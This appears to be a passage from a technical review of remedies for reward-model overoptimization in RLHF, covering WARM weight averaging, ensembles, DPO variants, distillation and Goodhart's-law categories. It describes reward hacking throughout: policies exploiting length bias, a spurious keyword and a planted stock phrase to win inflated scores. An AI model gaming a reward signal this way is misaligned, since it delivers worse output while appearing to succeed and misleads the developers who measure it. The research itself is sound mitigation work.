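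### Averaging parameters and averaging scores

If two reward models are close together, averaging their parameters has nearly the same effect as averaging their scores. Let $\delta = \phi_1 - \phi_2$, and let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the score at the midpoint. A Taylor expansion gives

$$r_{(\phi_1+\phi_2)/2}(x,y) \approx \frac{r_{\phi_1}(x,y) + r_{\phi_2}(x,y)}{2} - \frac{1}{8}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

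The last term is small when $\delta$ is small. On clean data, the averaged model and the two-member ensemble had almost the same accuracy curves.

The averaged model and the ensemble gave different results when Ramé and colleagues swapped a quarter of the training labels. Single reward models memorized many of the mistakes, matching the swapped labels between about a third and just over half of the time. The averaged model matched them less often than the ensemble did. It was also slightly less accurate than the ensemble on the correct training labels, but more accurate on summaries from new sources. That advantage was modest, since all the accuracies on new summaries for the pair of models in the main plot fell within a range of about one percentage point.

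To explain this, Ramé and colleagues use a simplified reward model with two layers. One layer picks out features of the response, and the other turns them into a score. Each possible feature $j$ has a vector $z_j$, and all these vectors are at right angles to one another. Run $i$ either learns feature $j$ ($f_{ij}=1$) or doesn't ($f_{ij}=0$), and it learns it with probability $p_j$. The scoring layer then uses exactly the features that the run has learned. For an example with label $y$ (either 1 or −1), the score is

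$$r_i \approx \Big(\sum_j f_{ij}z_j\Big)^{\!\top}\Big(\sum_k f_{ik}\,y\,z_k\Big) = y\sum_j f_{ij}^2\,\lVert z_j\rVert^2$$

The terms that pair two different features vanish because their vectors are at right angles. Each $f_{ij}$ appears twice, once for each layer. The repetition makes no difference in a single model, since $1^2 = 1$ and $0^2 = 0$.

A prediction ensemble averages the finished scores, so the weight on feature $j$ becomes the average of $f_{ij}^2$, which is $p_j$. WARM averages each layer separately before multiplying them. The average of $f_{ij}$ is $p_j$ in both layers, so the product is $p_j^2$. With many models,

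$$r_{\text{ens}} \to y\sum_j p_j\,\lVert z_j\rVert^2, \qquad r_{\text{WARM}} \to y\sum_j p_j^2\,\lVert z_j\rVert^2$$

A feature that every run learns has $p = 1$ and keeps its full weight under both methods. A feature that one run in five learns has $p = 0.2$, so its weight is 0.2 in the ensemble and 0.04 in the averaged model.

With only a few models, WARM suppresses such a feature less. The expected weight for $M$ models is $p^2 + p(1-p)/M$. For $p = 0.2$, this gives:

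| Models combined | Ensemble | WARM |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.056 |
| Very many | 0.20 | 0.04 |

Averaging the models' weights instead of their predictions can change which response ranks first, so WARM can affect best-of-n sampling as well as reinforcement learning. Suppose every run gives a sound response 1.0 point for its good qualities. Every run gives a bad response only 0.4 points for its good qualities, but one run in five adds 4 points for a quirk. With many models, the ensemble's mean score for the bad response is $0.4 + 0.2 \times 4 = 1.2$, which ranks it first. Its score under WARM is $0.4 + 0.2^2 \times 4 = 0.56$, so the sound response ranks first.

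If every run rewards the quirk, both methods give the bad response 4.4.

### What the derivation assumes and predicts

The argument relies on the strong assumptions that features don't overlap, that a run learns each one completely or not at all, that the inputs have almost no noise, and that the scoring layer has unlimited training data. Real reward models start from the same pretrained network and probably differ more in how strongly they use a feature than in whether they have learned it.

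Real networks also have many layers. Ramé and colleagues suggest that the weight would be $p^L$ in a network with $L$ layers, which would almost erase any feature that some runs miss. They measured small differences in accuracy, which don't look like such an extreme effect, so the derivation is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Even so, it usefully predicts that averaging will preserve errors the reward models share. If they all prefer longer summaries, for example, the averaged model will too. Ramé and colleagues give this example and say that WARM doesn't remove every bias in the preference data.

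The formula also suggests that weight averaging can make a shared bias relatively more important, because WARM favors whatever features the runs have in common, whether or not they indicate quality. Suppose every run learns to reward length, only half learn to check a summary against its source, and the two features are equally strong. Length then counts twice as much as accuracy in the ensemble but four times as much in the averaged model.

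The method also loses two advantages of ensembles. A single model produces a single score, so a cautious scoring rule has no disagreement to penalize. In the example above, worst-case scoring would also have rejected the bad response, because four runs in five ignore the quirk. WARM also requires shared pretraining, so it can't combine models with different pretraining seeds, which made the strongest ensembles in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

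### Results under best-of-n sampling

Ramé and colleagues tested WARM on summaries of Reddit posts. A large language model, PaLM-L, supplied the preference labels, and the reward models used the much smaller PaLM-XXS. The researchers measured quality with a control reward and with PaLM-L's own preference between two summaries. The control reward came from a separate reward model that was larger than the ones under test and had different pretraining.

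The tests used 15,000 posts with the PaLM policy ($n$ up to 8) and 1,000 posts with the T5 policy ($n$ up to 1,000). Both tests were run with clean labels and again with a quarter of the labels swapped.

WARM with two models got a higher control reward than a two-member ensemble and the two best single reward models, and WARM with six models did even better. With T5 and clean labels, its lead over the most accurate single model reached about 0.35 points, where the plotted scores ran from roughly 3 to 7. With swapped labels, the lead reached about 0.6. The larger lead with swapped labels fits the prediction that averaging helps most when individual runs memorize different mistakes.

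With PaLM-L as the judge, the summaries that WARM selected beat randomly selected ones up to 92.5% of the time. Random selection is a weak baseline that every reward model in the test beat, so direct comparisons with WARM's choices are more informative. The weakest alternative's choices beat those of six-model WARM roughly 40% of the time with clean labels and 30% with swapped labels.

The most accurate single reward model was not always the best for selection. With the T5 policy and clean labels, the second most accurate model achieved a higher control reward than the most accurate one. Coste and colleagues had the same difficulty choosing a reward model by its validation loss. Averaging several models makes that choice less important.

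These results show that WARM selects better summaries, but they don't show that it prevents overoptimization under best-of-n sampling. Ramé and colleagues plot the absolute control reward in the appendix and report no decline for any reward model, including the single ones. They say performance kept improving as $n$ grew, and take this as confirmation that best-of-n sampling limits reward hacking. WARM had no collapse to prevent at $n = 1{,}000$, the largest value they tested.

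The appendix also includes a version of Gao and colleagues' simulation, in which the control reward model supplied the training labels. WARM again did better than the single models and the two-member ensemble. Ramé and colleagues preferred the PaLM-L labels for their main tests because they found the simulation less realistic and it changed how much the reward models differed.

### Results under reinforcement learning

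For reinforcement learning, the researchers trained policies based on PaLM-XS with a variant of REINFORCE that subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward. The KL penalty was 0.003 with clean labels and 0.01 with swapped ones.

The control reward rose at first and then collapsed. Averaging the weights of more reward models delayed the collapse and raised the control reward at a given KL divergence. With a two-member ensemble, the control reward collapsed early and was much lower than with WARM using the same number of models. WARM also did better than the ensemble and the single models when a quarter of the labels were swapped.

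After 3,500 steps, the policy trained with six-model WARM beat the starting model 99.8% of the time, the highest rate of any policy in the experiment. It also won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the most accurate single reward model.

The 79.4% figure is for a WARM policy at its best point in training, and a developer would need some reliable measure of quality to know when to stop there. The comparison also used the same KL penalty for both reward models, although Ramé and colleagues found that the best penalty for WARM is lower than for a single model. Tuning the penalty separately for each could widen or narrow the gap.

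WARM can't replace the penalty. When the researchers reduced it to 0.001, the control reward in some runs fell from a peak near 10 to far below zero.

Averaging ten models delayed the collapse further than averaging six, but did not raise the peak. Ramé and colleagues suspect this is because the four extra models were individually less accurate. The experiment can't separate the effect of using more models from that of using less accurate ones.

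### How strong the comparison with ensembles is

The largest ensemble in these experiments had two members, while WARM averaged up to ten models. Ramé and colleagues kept the ensemble small to save computation. The comparison is reasonable for a developer with enough compute to run only one or two reward models, since ten-model WARM takes less compute to run than a two-member ensemble. But it doesn't show that averaging ten models' parameters is better than averaging their scores.

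The fairest comparison is between WARM and the ensemble when both combined the same two reward models, because neither had an advantage in data or training. WARM did better under both optimizers. A possible reason, based on the simplified derivation, is that a feature only one of the two models has learned gets a weight of a half in the ensemble but a quarter in WARM.

Ramé and colleagues tested only mean scoring, and cite Eisenstein and colleagues' results to support that choice. Those results may not apply to the corrupted-label tests, since cautious rules clearly outperformed mean scoring under PPO in Coste and colleagues' noisy-label experiments.

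Another limitation is that PaLM-L both labeled the training data and decided the win rates, the same double role that the gold model had in Coste and colleagues' simulation. The control reward model provides a partial check because it was pretrained differently, and it did reveal the collapse. But the experiments include no human judgments, so they don't measure how much the policies exploited preferences of PaLM-L that people don't share.

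### Later tests of WARM

Later studies use WARM as a baseline for their own methods, usually under PPO alone. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-8B policies with WARM, which averaged six reward models, and with ensembles of five. Their own method, EPPO, penalizes a change in the policy's internal activations that tends to accompany reward hacking. They used GPT-4 to compare the EPPO policy with each of the others.

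These comparisons indirectly rank the other remedies. The table gives EPPO's wins minus its losses, in percentage points, so a lower number means the other policy did better.

| Policy compared with EPPO | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 69 | 68 | 56 | 53 |
| Single reward model with KL penalty | 48 | 25 | 31 | 39 |
| Ensemble, mean | 55 | 55 | 41 | 32 |
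| Ensemble, worst-case | 33 | 50 | 22 | 38 |
| Ensemble, variance-penalized | 49 | 52 | 28 | 16 |
| WARM | 45 | 42 | 34 | 20 |

WARM beat the mean-scoring ensemble on all four tests, even though the ensemble was much larger than the one in the original study. This supports Ramé and colleagues' main claim. But WARM did not consistently beat the cautious ensembles. Worst-case scoring did better on helpfulness and AlpacaFarm, and variance-penalized scoring did better on AlpacaFarm and summaries. Some of these gaps are only a few points and may be noise.

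A single reward model with a KL penalty also did better than WARM on harmlessness and slightly better on AlpacaFarm. A developer who has not tuned the KL penalty should probably do so before training six reward models. In a separate analysis of the policies' responses, Miao and colleagues found that WARM and the ensembles greatly reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2025) tested a different way of averaging parameters. They copied parts of a language model into eight "experts", sub-networks that can specialize in different inputs, and trained them on preference data. One expert was always active, while the others were active only for some inputs. They then merged the experts into a single reward model of ordinary size.

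In PPO experiments with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the better versions of this method generally achieved higher gold rewards than WARM or four-model ensembles. This was a weak test of WARM because it averaged only three models, and only their learning rates were deliberately varied. The gold model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies, so it could share their mistakes.

Merging the experts did not always help. With six active experts, gold reward under the merged reward model reached a higher peak but then declined. When Fu and Xue kept the experts separate, gold reward generally rose throughout training. With four active experts, the merged model reached high gold rewards earlier and stayed fairly stable. In at least some configurations, then, averaging parameters apparently can remove something that protects against overoptimization.

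The saving in computation is much clearer. The merged model took 382 milliseconds to score a batch, the same as an ordinary reward model, while the four-member ensemble took 1,544.

Only one of these later studies, *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026), used both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. It compared WARM with two other robust reward models on preference data in which an irrelevant keyword was correlated with quality. The three models gave nearly identical results under best-of-16 sampling. Under PPO, however, the share of responses containing the keyword peaked at 100% with WARM and at 59% and 67% with the other two.

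The result for WARM matches the derivation's prediction for a feature that every run learns. All three reward models gave higher scores to responses with the keyword, so the result doesn't show that the other two had solved the problem. Their policies used the keyword less but also improved less, reaching win rates of 64% and 70% against the starting model, while WARM's exceeded 90%. Part of their apparent robustness may therefore have come from weaker optimization. Neither the difference in keyword use nor the difference in win rate appeared under best-of-16 sampling.

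## Carrying a remedy over to direct preference optimization

Ensembles and WARM both change the score that a response receives. DPO doesn't use such a score during training, so a developer has to get the benefit another way. The developer can use a better reward model to label the preference pairs beforehand or to remove doubtful ones. Another option is distillation, which trains the policy to reproduce the reward model's score difference for each pair. The developer can also train several policies with DPO and combine them, since each has an implicit reward. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats et al., 2024) points out that ensembles and similar remedies are easy to apply when the policy generates new responses during training, but harder to use with a fixed dataset.

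### What a preference label discards

A label records only which of two responses scored higher. An increasing transformation of the scores therefore changes neither the labels nor the choice in best-of-n sampling. Cautious scoring can change a label, but only by reversing the order of the two scores.

In the earlier ensemble example, all five reward models scored a good response 0.5. One model scored a bad response 3.0, while the other four scored it close to zero. The table shows the label under three scoring methods and how much the best policy for PPO's objective would favor the bad response when $\beta = 1$.

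| Score used | Lead of the bad response | Change in its probability relative to the good one under PPO's objective | Response that the DPO label prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one faulty model | 2.5 | × 12 | Bad |
| Mean of five | 0.1 | × 1.1 | Bad |
| Lowest of five | −0.7 | × 0.5 | Good |

Averaging removes nearly all the damage under PPO's objective, but it makes no difference to DPO because the label stays the same. A hard label also exaggerates small leads, since a lead of 0.1 points has the same effect as a lead of 10. Fisch and colleagues prove that if no response appears in more than one pair and the policy is flexible enough, the DPO loss keeps falling as the rejected response's probability shrinks towards zero relative to the preferred one's. A larger $\beta$ slows this down, but the limit is still zero.

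A developer could avoid this with soft labels. A lead of 0.1 corresponds to a 52.5% preference, and a DPO loss weighted by that percentage is lowest when the implicit rewards also differ by 0.1. The developer could also drop pairs on which the ensemble members disagree. This removes some bad labels but leaves the policy with fewer comparisons to learn from.

The reward model has more influence if it also decides which responses form a pair. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) generated five responses to each prompt and kept the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. Choosing the preferred response this way is best-of-5 sampling, which has a KL of only about 0.8 nats from the reference policy. If the reference policy writes a badly overrated response once in a thousand samples, about 0.5% of the sets of five will contain it. The reward model's errors also can't compound as they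 do under PPO, unless the developer generates new pairs from the trained policy and trains again.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

The main evidence that DPO overoptimizes comes from the 2024 experiments by Rafailov and colleagues. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They used seven values of $\beta$ for each size and repeated the experiment with two relatives of DPO, called IPO and SLiC. All three methods use the difference $z$ between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, but they put it into different losses:

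| Method | Loss | Effect once $z$ exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(z)$ | Keeps pushing $z$ up, more and more weakly |
| IPO | $(z-1)^2$ | Pushes $z$ back down |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-z)$ | Stops pushing |

GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset. For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL increased, often peaking after the first quarter of the data. The 1-billion-parameter models reached high KL values and deteriorated almost immediately. The larger models deteriorated less, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about six points, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact peak of any one curve. Rafailov and colleagues saw similar curves for DPO and SLiC with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma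 model on dialogue data.

IPO's advantage suggests that it helps if the loss limits how far the implicit rewards can separate. SLiC also has a finite target, but it did about as badly as DPO, perhaps because it doesn't penalize a policy for going past the target.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$, also fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$, the form they used for best-of-n sampling, fitted about equally well. The fits therefore don't show that DPO behaves more like PPO than like best-of-n sampling.

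It is hard to tell when to stop DPO training. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between a policy's win rate and how accurately its implicit reward ranked the comparisons. Training loss predicted win rate no better. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) also found that stopping at the lowest validation loss selected a suboptimal policy.

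### Why better labels may not be enough

DPO doesn't score new responses during training, so Rafailov and colleagues suggest that its overoptimization may have a different cause from PPO's. A finite set of comparisons leaves the probability of most responses unconstrained, as in their three-response example.

Suppose a preferred response has a probability of 2% and a rejected one 1%. If the policy halves both, their ratio doesn't change, so neither does the DPO loss for that pair. The 1.5 percentage points taken from them go to other responses, and the loss doesn't depend on which ones unless they appear in other pairs. Even 92,000 comparisons cover a tiny fraction of the summaries a model could write.

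Rafailov and colleagues showed this with a small network that made three choices in a row, with three options each time. They first trained it on three example sequences, then gave it a single preference between two of them. With DPO, IPO and SLiC alike, a substantial share of the probability moved to sequences outside the preference data. DPO's results varied a lot between runs. A single comparison is an extreme case, but it let them track the probability of every sequence.

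They also offer a token-level explanation. DPO can be viewed as estimating the value of each partial response from the values of all possible next tokens, including tokens that never follow it in the data. The estimate is a soft maximum, which is close to the highest of those values when $\beta$ is small, so a single overestimated value can inflate it. This would help explain why overoptimization is worse when the KL constraint is loose. It also makes the cause look more like PPO's, since the implicit reward model has to score text unlike its training data.

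Fisch and colleagues show where the lost probability can go in a simple model that ignores word order. Suppose the preferred response is "the cat sat" and the rejected one is "the dog sat". DPO raises the probability of "cat" and lowers that of "dog". Eventually the rise in "cat" also lowers the probability of "the" and "sat", so "cat cat cat" becomes more likely than the preferred response. Real language models use context and word order, so they don't necessarily fail this badly, but the example shows that training on pairs of similar responses can be especially risky.

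The probability of preferred responses can fall while the model improves. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, win rates at first rose as that probability fell, and only later declined.

PPO samples from the current policy, so its KL penalty also applies to responses missing from the preference data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), describes a theoretical result with the same implication. To be sure of finding the best policy, methods such as DPO need data covering the responses of every policy they might learn, while online reinforcement learning needs data covering only the best policy's responses.

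An experiment in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) supports this view. The same gold reward model labeled the pairs of summaries and judged the trained policies, but the performance of DPO with a weak KL constraint still peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined. A more reliable labeler would probably not have prevented this. Cleaning the labels can remove errors that DPO would otherwise learn, but it doesn't constrain responses that appear in no pair.

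### Correcting for length

Length is a useful test case because preference data are known to often favor long responses, and length is easy to measure. Rafailov and colleagues added an existing length penalty to DPO for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The penalty improved length-adjusted win rates, but the policy still overoptimized, perhaps more than before, and did worse than ordinary DPO over part of the KL range.

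They then measured how well length alone predicted the implicit reward, and found that it did so best for small models and for models under a tight KL constraint. They hypothesize that a policy relies on simple features of the data when it has little capacity or must stay close to the reference model. Larger models relied less on length but still overoptimized, so they must have been exploiting something else as well.

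For reinforcement learning, *ODIN* (2024) removes length from the reward model itself. The reward model has two scoring layers, one for quality ($r_Q$) and one for length ($r_L$), and their sum has to predict the human preferences. An extra loss pushes the two apart:

$$\big|\rho(r_Q, L)\big| - \rho(r_L, L)$$

where $L$ is the response's length and $\rho$ is the correlation within a batch. Minimizing this loss makes $r_L$ follow length and $r_Q$ ignore it. The developer then discards $r_L$ and trains the policy on $r_Q$ alone.

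In tests with 7-billion-parameter models, this cut the rank correlation between score and length from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But some of the bias remained. When people had preferred the shorter response, the ordinary reward model agreed with them 39.3% of the time and ODIN's 45.4%, still worse than guessing.

The ODIN paper trained many policies with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, and compared the best GPT-4 scores that policies trained with each reward model achieved at a given response length. ODIN did better than an ordinary reward model under both algorithms, even when the ordinary one was combined with reward clipping and a length penalty. Eight students who compared responses of similar length also preferred ODIN's.

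The two studies measured different things, so they don't show that length remedies work under reinforcement learning and fail under DPO. Rafailov and colleagues followed quality as KL grew, whereas *ODIN* compares quality at a given length. ODIN's policies might also have declined with more optimization. The remedies differ too. ODIN changes what the reward model learns, while the DPO penalty adjusts the objective and leaves the comparisons unchanged.

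The result can also depend on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues tested length-penalized DPO on dialogue, measuring how often its answers beat the preferred answers in the dataset. The penalty raised the win rate from 81.8% to 83.9% when a reward model judged the answers, but lowered it from 71.1% to 58.0% when GPT-4 did. The shorter answers may have been worse, or GPT-4 may have favored longer ones, a bias that *ODIN* also warns about.

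### Changing the DPO loss

Since better labels leave unseen responses unconstrained, several researchers have changed the loss instead. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes χPO, which requires changing only one line of DPO. Let $u = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be how much more likely a response has become. DPO's implicit reward is $\beta\log u$. As *SquareχPO* (2025) sets out, χPO replaces $\log u$ with

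$$\phi(u) = u + \log u$$

The extra $u$ comes from adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, which penalizes large increases in probability much more heavily. If $\beta = 1$ and one response's implicit reward is 4.6 points higher than that of a response whose probability hasn't changed, the first response's probability has grown 100-fold under DPO but only about 4.2-fold under χPO. Huang's alternative to best-of-n sampling uses chi-squared divergence for the same reason, so researchers have adapted this idea to both optimizers.

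χPO also comes with a guarantee, which depends on how well the data cover the policy it is compared with. For a single prompt, the measure of coverage is

$$C^* = \sum_y \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi^*$ is that policy and $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset. If $\pi^*$ always gives an answer that makes up half of the data, $C^*$ is 2. For a policy that always gives a one-in-a-million answer, it is a million. The guarantee for χPO uses the value for the policy a developer would like to match, while guarantees for DPO use the worst value among all policies. But χPO's guarantee assumes that the reference policy wrote the responses in the dataset, which is often untrue.

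Nguyen and colleagues examine how DPO limits drift. Near the start of training, the DPO loss behaves like a reward for separating the two responses plus a penalty on the squared difference between their log ratios. If the responses came from the current policy, this penalty would push the policy in the same direction as a KL penalty. As the policy moves away from the fixed data, the two penalties no longer push in the same direction, and the DPO penalty can even shift probability towards unseen responses.

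Their remedy, importance sampling, multiplies each pair's loss by the kind of weight that Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama used to refit reward models during PPO. In DPO, this weight is the product of the two responses' probabilities under the current policy, divided by the same product under the reference policy, and it is capped so that a few pairs don't dominate. Because the policy is also the reward model, one weighted loss updates both. If both responses in a pair fall to a tenth of their original probability, the pair's weight falls to a hundredth. Training therefore slows as the policy moves away from the data.

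Nguyen and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On summaries with a weak KL constraint, DPO and most of its variants overoptimized, but χPO and importance sampling did not. Importance sampling settled at about 30 nats and had the highest average win rates across the constraint strengths they tried. The results on other tasks were less clear:

| Method | Dialogue, GPT-4 win rate | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench score |
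|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.8% | 5.39 |
| DPO plus training on preferred responses | 66.5% | 5.8% | 5.29 |
| χPO | 67.2% | 6.9% | 5.09 |
| DPO with importance sampling | 74.0% | 6.3% | 5.44 |

χPO did best on AlpacaEval and worst on MT-Bench. All the methods used $\beta = 0.05$, which is a much stronger restraint in χPO than in DPO because of the extra term. Tuning $\beta$ for each method might change the order. Importance sampling is better supported by the summarization results, which cover several values of $\beta$ and follow the policies throughout training.

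### Distilling scores from a family of reward models

Distillation keeps the information that labels discard. Fisch and colleagues first train an ordinary reward model, then train the policy to reproduce its score differences by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\Delta r - \Delta\hat r_\theta\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\Delta r$ is the reward model's score for one response minus its score for the other, and $\Delta\hat r_\theta$ is the same difference in the policy's implicit rewards. A lead of 0.1 points now remains a lead of 0.1 points. Reward shaping and ensemble averaging can therefore affect the policy even when they don't reverse a pair. The reward model scores the dataset once, before training, so the method stays almost as simple as DPO. With enough varied data, the result is the same policy that PPO's objective would select, but the proof requires data that cover every possible response.

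To allow for errors in the reward model, Fisch and colleagues use several reward models $r_1,\dots,r_k$ and look for the policy that does best under the least favorable one:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{i}\;\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_i] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_i] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

Subtracting the reference policy's average score removes any constant difference between the reward models. In practice, the policy is trained to match whichever reward model it already fits best in each batch, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

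This resembles worst-case scoring, but it takes the minimum after averaging over responses. Suppose one reward model gives lists 4 points and flattery −1, another does the reverse, and both give a sound answer 1 point. Under worst-case scoring, lists and flattery each get −1, so the sound answer scores highest. But a policy that writes lists half the time and flattery the other half averages 1.5 points under both models. If the KL penalty is weak and both models score the reference policy equally, that policy scores higher on the objective above than one that always gives the sound answer.

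Fisch and colleagues tested distillation on pairs of summaries with a deliberate length bias. They relabeled the pairs with an oracle reward model, then chose training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. From each set, they drew five subsets with different degrees of length bias and trained a reward model on each. Distillation did about as well as DPO and IPO when the preference data were unbiased and significantly better when the data were biased, particularly in its cautious versions.

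The researchers deliberately built the five reward models to differ in how they scored length. A developer who knows which bias to expect can copy this design. The result is weaker evidence for ensembles whose members differ only in their random seeds, since they might all learn the same preference for long summaries.

### Combining several DPO policies

Barla and colleagues build an ensemble without training any separate reward model. Their method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into $L$ separate subsets and trains a small adapter on each with a slightly more cautious version of DPO. It then combines the resulting policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_L$ by taking the lowest probability that any of them gives to a response:

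$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \min_{\ell}\; \pi_\ell(y\mid x)\,e^{-\zeta_\ell(x)}$$

The term $\zeta_\ell(x)$ corrects for offsets between the ensemble members on each prompt. Such offsets can also ruin worst-case scoring in ordinary ensembles. Ignoring this term, suppose three policies give an odd response probabilities of 60%, 1% and 2%, and a sound response 30%, 40% and 35%. The lowest values are 1% and 30%, so the combined policy is 30 times as likely to write the sound response as the odd one. Averaging the three policies would make it only about 1.7 times as likely.

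Unlike χPO, PEPO doesn't require knowing the distribution that produced the data. PEPO's proof covers only a simplified case with a finite list of prompts and responses, each with its own probability to learn. The experiments used UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many models, including GPT-4, so the assumption behind χPO's guarantee doesn't hold. The win rates below are against each starting model on AlpacaEval 2, measured at each method's best point in training.

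| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO plus training on preferred responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

Ordinary DPO improved for the first few passes through the data and then declined sharply. PEPO, with three ensemble members for Llama and two for the 7-billion-parameter models, improved and then leveled off. Adding more members made the 7-billion-parameter models worse because each member had less data. Coste and colleagues saw no such loss with up to five reward models, each trained on the full dataset.

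The method makes generation slower. To sample exactly from the combined policy, the system has one member propose a whole response, then accepts it with a probability that depends on the other members. This can take many attempts when the members disagree. Barla and colleagues mostly used a faster version that combines the members at every token. Neither version produces a single set of weights that a developer could train further.

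Splitting the data at random helps against mistakes that depend on which examples a member happened to see. It can't remove a bias that runs through the whole dataset, such as a preference for long answers, because every subset will contain it.

### Testing one reward model under both best-of-n sampling and DPO

Very few studies have tested the same reward-model remedy under DPO and another optimizer. Liu and colleagues provide one of the clearest comparisons, using best-of-n sampling and DPO. Their remedy, RRM, targets features that look good regardless of the prompt, such as length, bold text or a stock opening phrase. They expand the training data with responses from other prompts. A response written for the prompt is labeled better than one written for a different prompt, and two responses written for different prompts are labeled a tie. Bold text then appears in both winning and losing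 responses, so the reward model is less likely to learn to favor it. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that this approach is effective.

Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model and an RRM from the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. For DPO, they used each reward model to pick the best and worst of five responses. They also trained one DPO policy on pairs they picked with ODIN. The win rates are against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.

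| Optimizer | Reward model | Win rate adjusted for length | Unadjusted win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | Ordinary | 36.9% | 50.1% | 3,072 |
| Best-of-8 | RRM | 47.7% | 53.2% | 1,770 |
| Best-of-64 | Ordinary | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
| Best-of-64 | RRM | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |
| DPO | Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| DPO | ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
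| DPO | RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |

RRM helped under both optimizers. Adjusted for length, its advantage was 19 points under DPO, compared with 11 points under best-of-$n$ sampling at $n = 8$ and 22 points at $n = 64$. The unadjusted gains were only 2 to 5 points, so much of the benefit came from giving answers of similar quality in far fewer words. The remedy carried over to DPO through preference labels alone, probably because a preference for length changes which answer ranks higher in many pairs, as well as the gap between their scores.

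ODIN's correction also carried over to DPO. It made answers about a third shorter and raised the adjusted win rate, but lowered the unadjusted rate by four points. Counting the original tests, researchers have used ODIN under PPO, ReMax and DPO, though with different language models and data.

Part of RRM's advantage may come from more training, because it learned from 2.4 million comparisons and the ordinary reward model learned from only 700,000. RRM was more accurate overall on a standard test of reward models, with 84.2% against the ordinary model's 80.6%, but less accurate on reasoning questions, with 90.6% against 94.6%.

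These results show that a better reward model can improve the output of both optimizers, but not whether RRM prevents overoptimization under either. With the ordinary reward model, both best-of-n win rates were still rising between $n = 8$ and $n = 64$, so there was no decline for RRM to prevent. For DPO, Liu and colleagues report one policy per reward model, without a curve of quality against KL. The 2025 design by Lou and colleagues improved results under PPO, DPO and best-of-n sampling, but a better result at one setting doesn't show that quality no longer falls with further optimization.

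Liu and colleagues also ran a more direct test of exploitation. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred responses in the training data, then inserted it at random into the candidates for best-of-n sampling. RRM selected responses with the phrase less often than the ordinary reward model did. They didn't repeat the test with DPO, so it doesn't show whether the labels would pass a preference for the phrase on to the policy, or whether the policy would then exaggerate it.

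## Working out which reward model errors were exploited

Suppose an ensemble prevents overoptimization under best-of-n sampling but not under PPO. Best-of-n sampling may never have reached the errors that PPO exploited. A developer therefore often can't safely infer that best-of-n sampling exploited member-specific errors, which the ensemble caught, while PPO exploited shared errors, which no ensemble could catch. Without that inference, the two experiments aren't enough to determine what is wrong with the reward model or whether more varied members would help.

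### Four ways a proxy can fail

Overoptimization is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind it:

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy is the goal plus noise, so choosing high scores also chooses lucky noise | Picking basketball players by height alone |
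| Extremal | Optimization reaches a range where the usual link between proxy and goal breaks down | A wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit |
| Causal | Changing the proxy directly leaves the goal unchanged | A teacher who raises grades without anyone learning more |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the proxy | People who breed cobras to collect a reward for dead ones |

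The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019). The paper calls regressional errors the easiest to beat, because anyone who knows how noisy a proxy is can discount its high scores accordingly. Extremal errors are harder to anticipate because they don't show up in typical cases.

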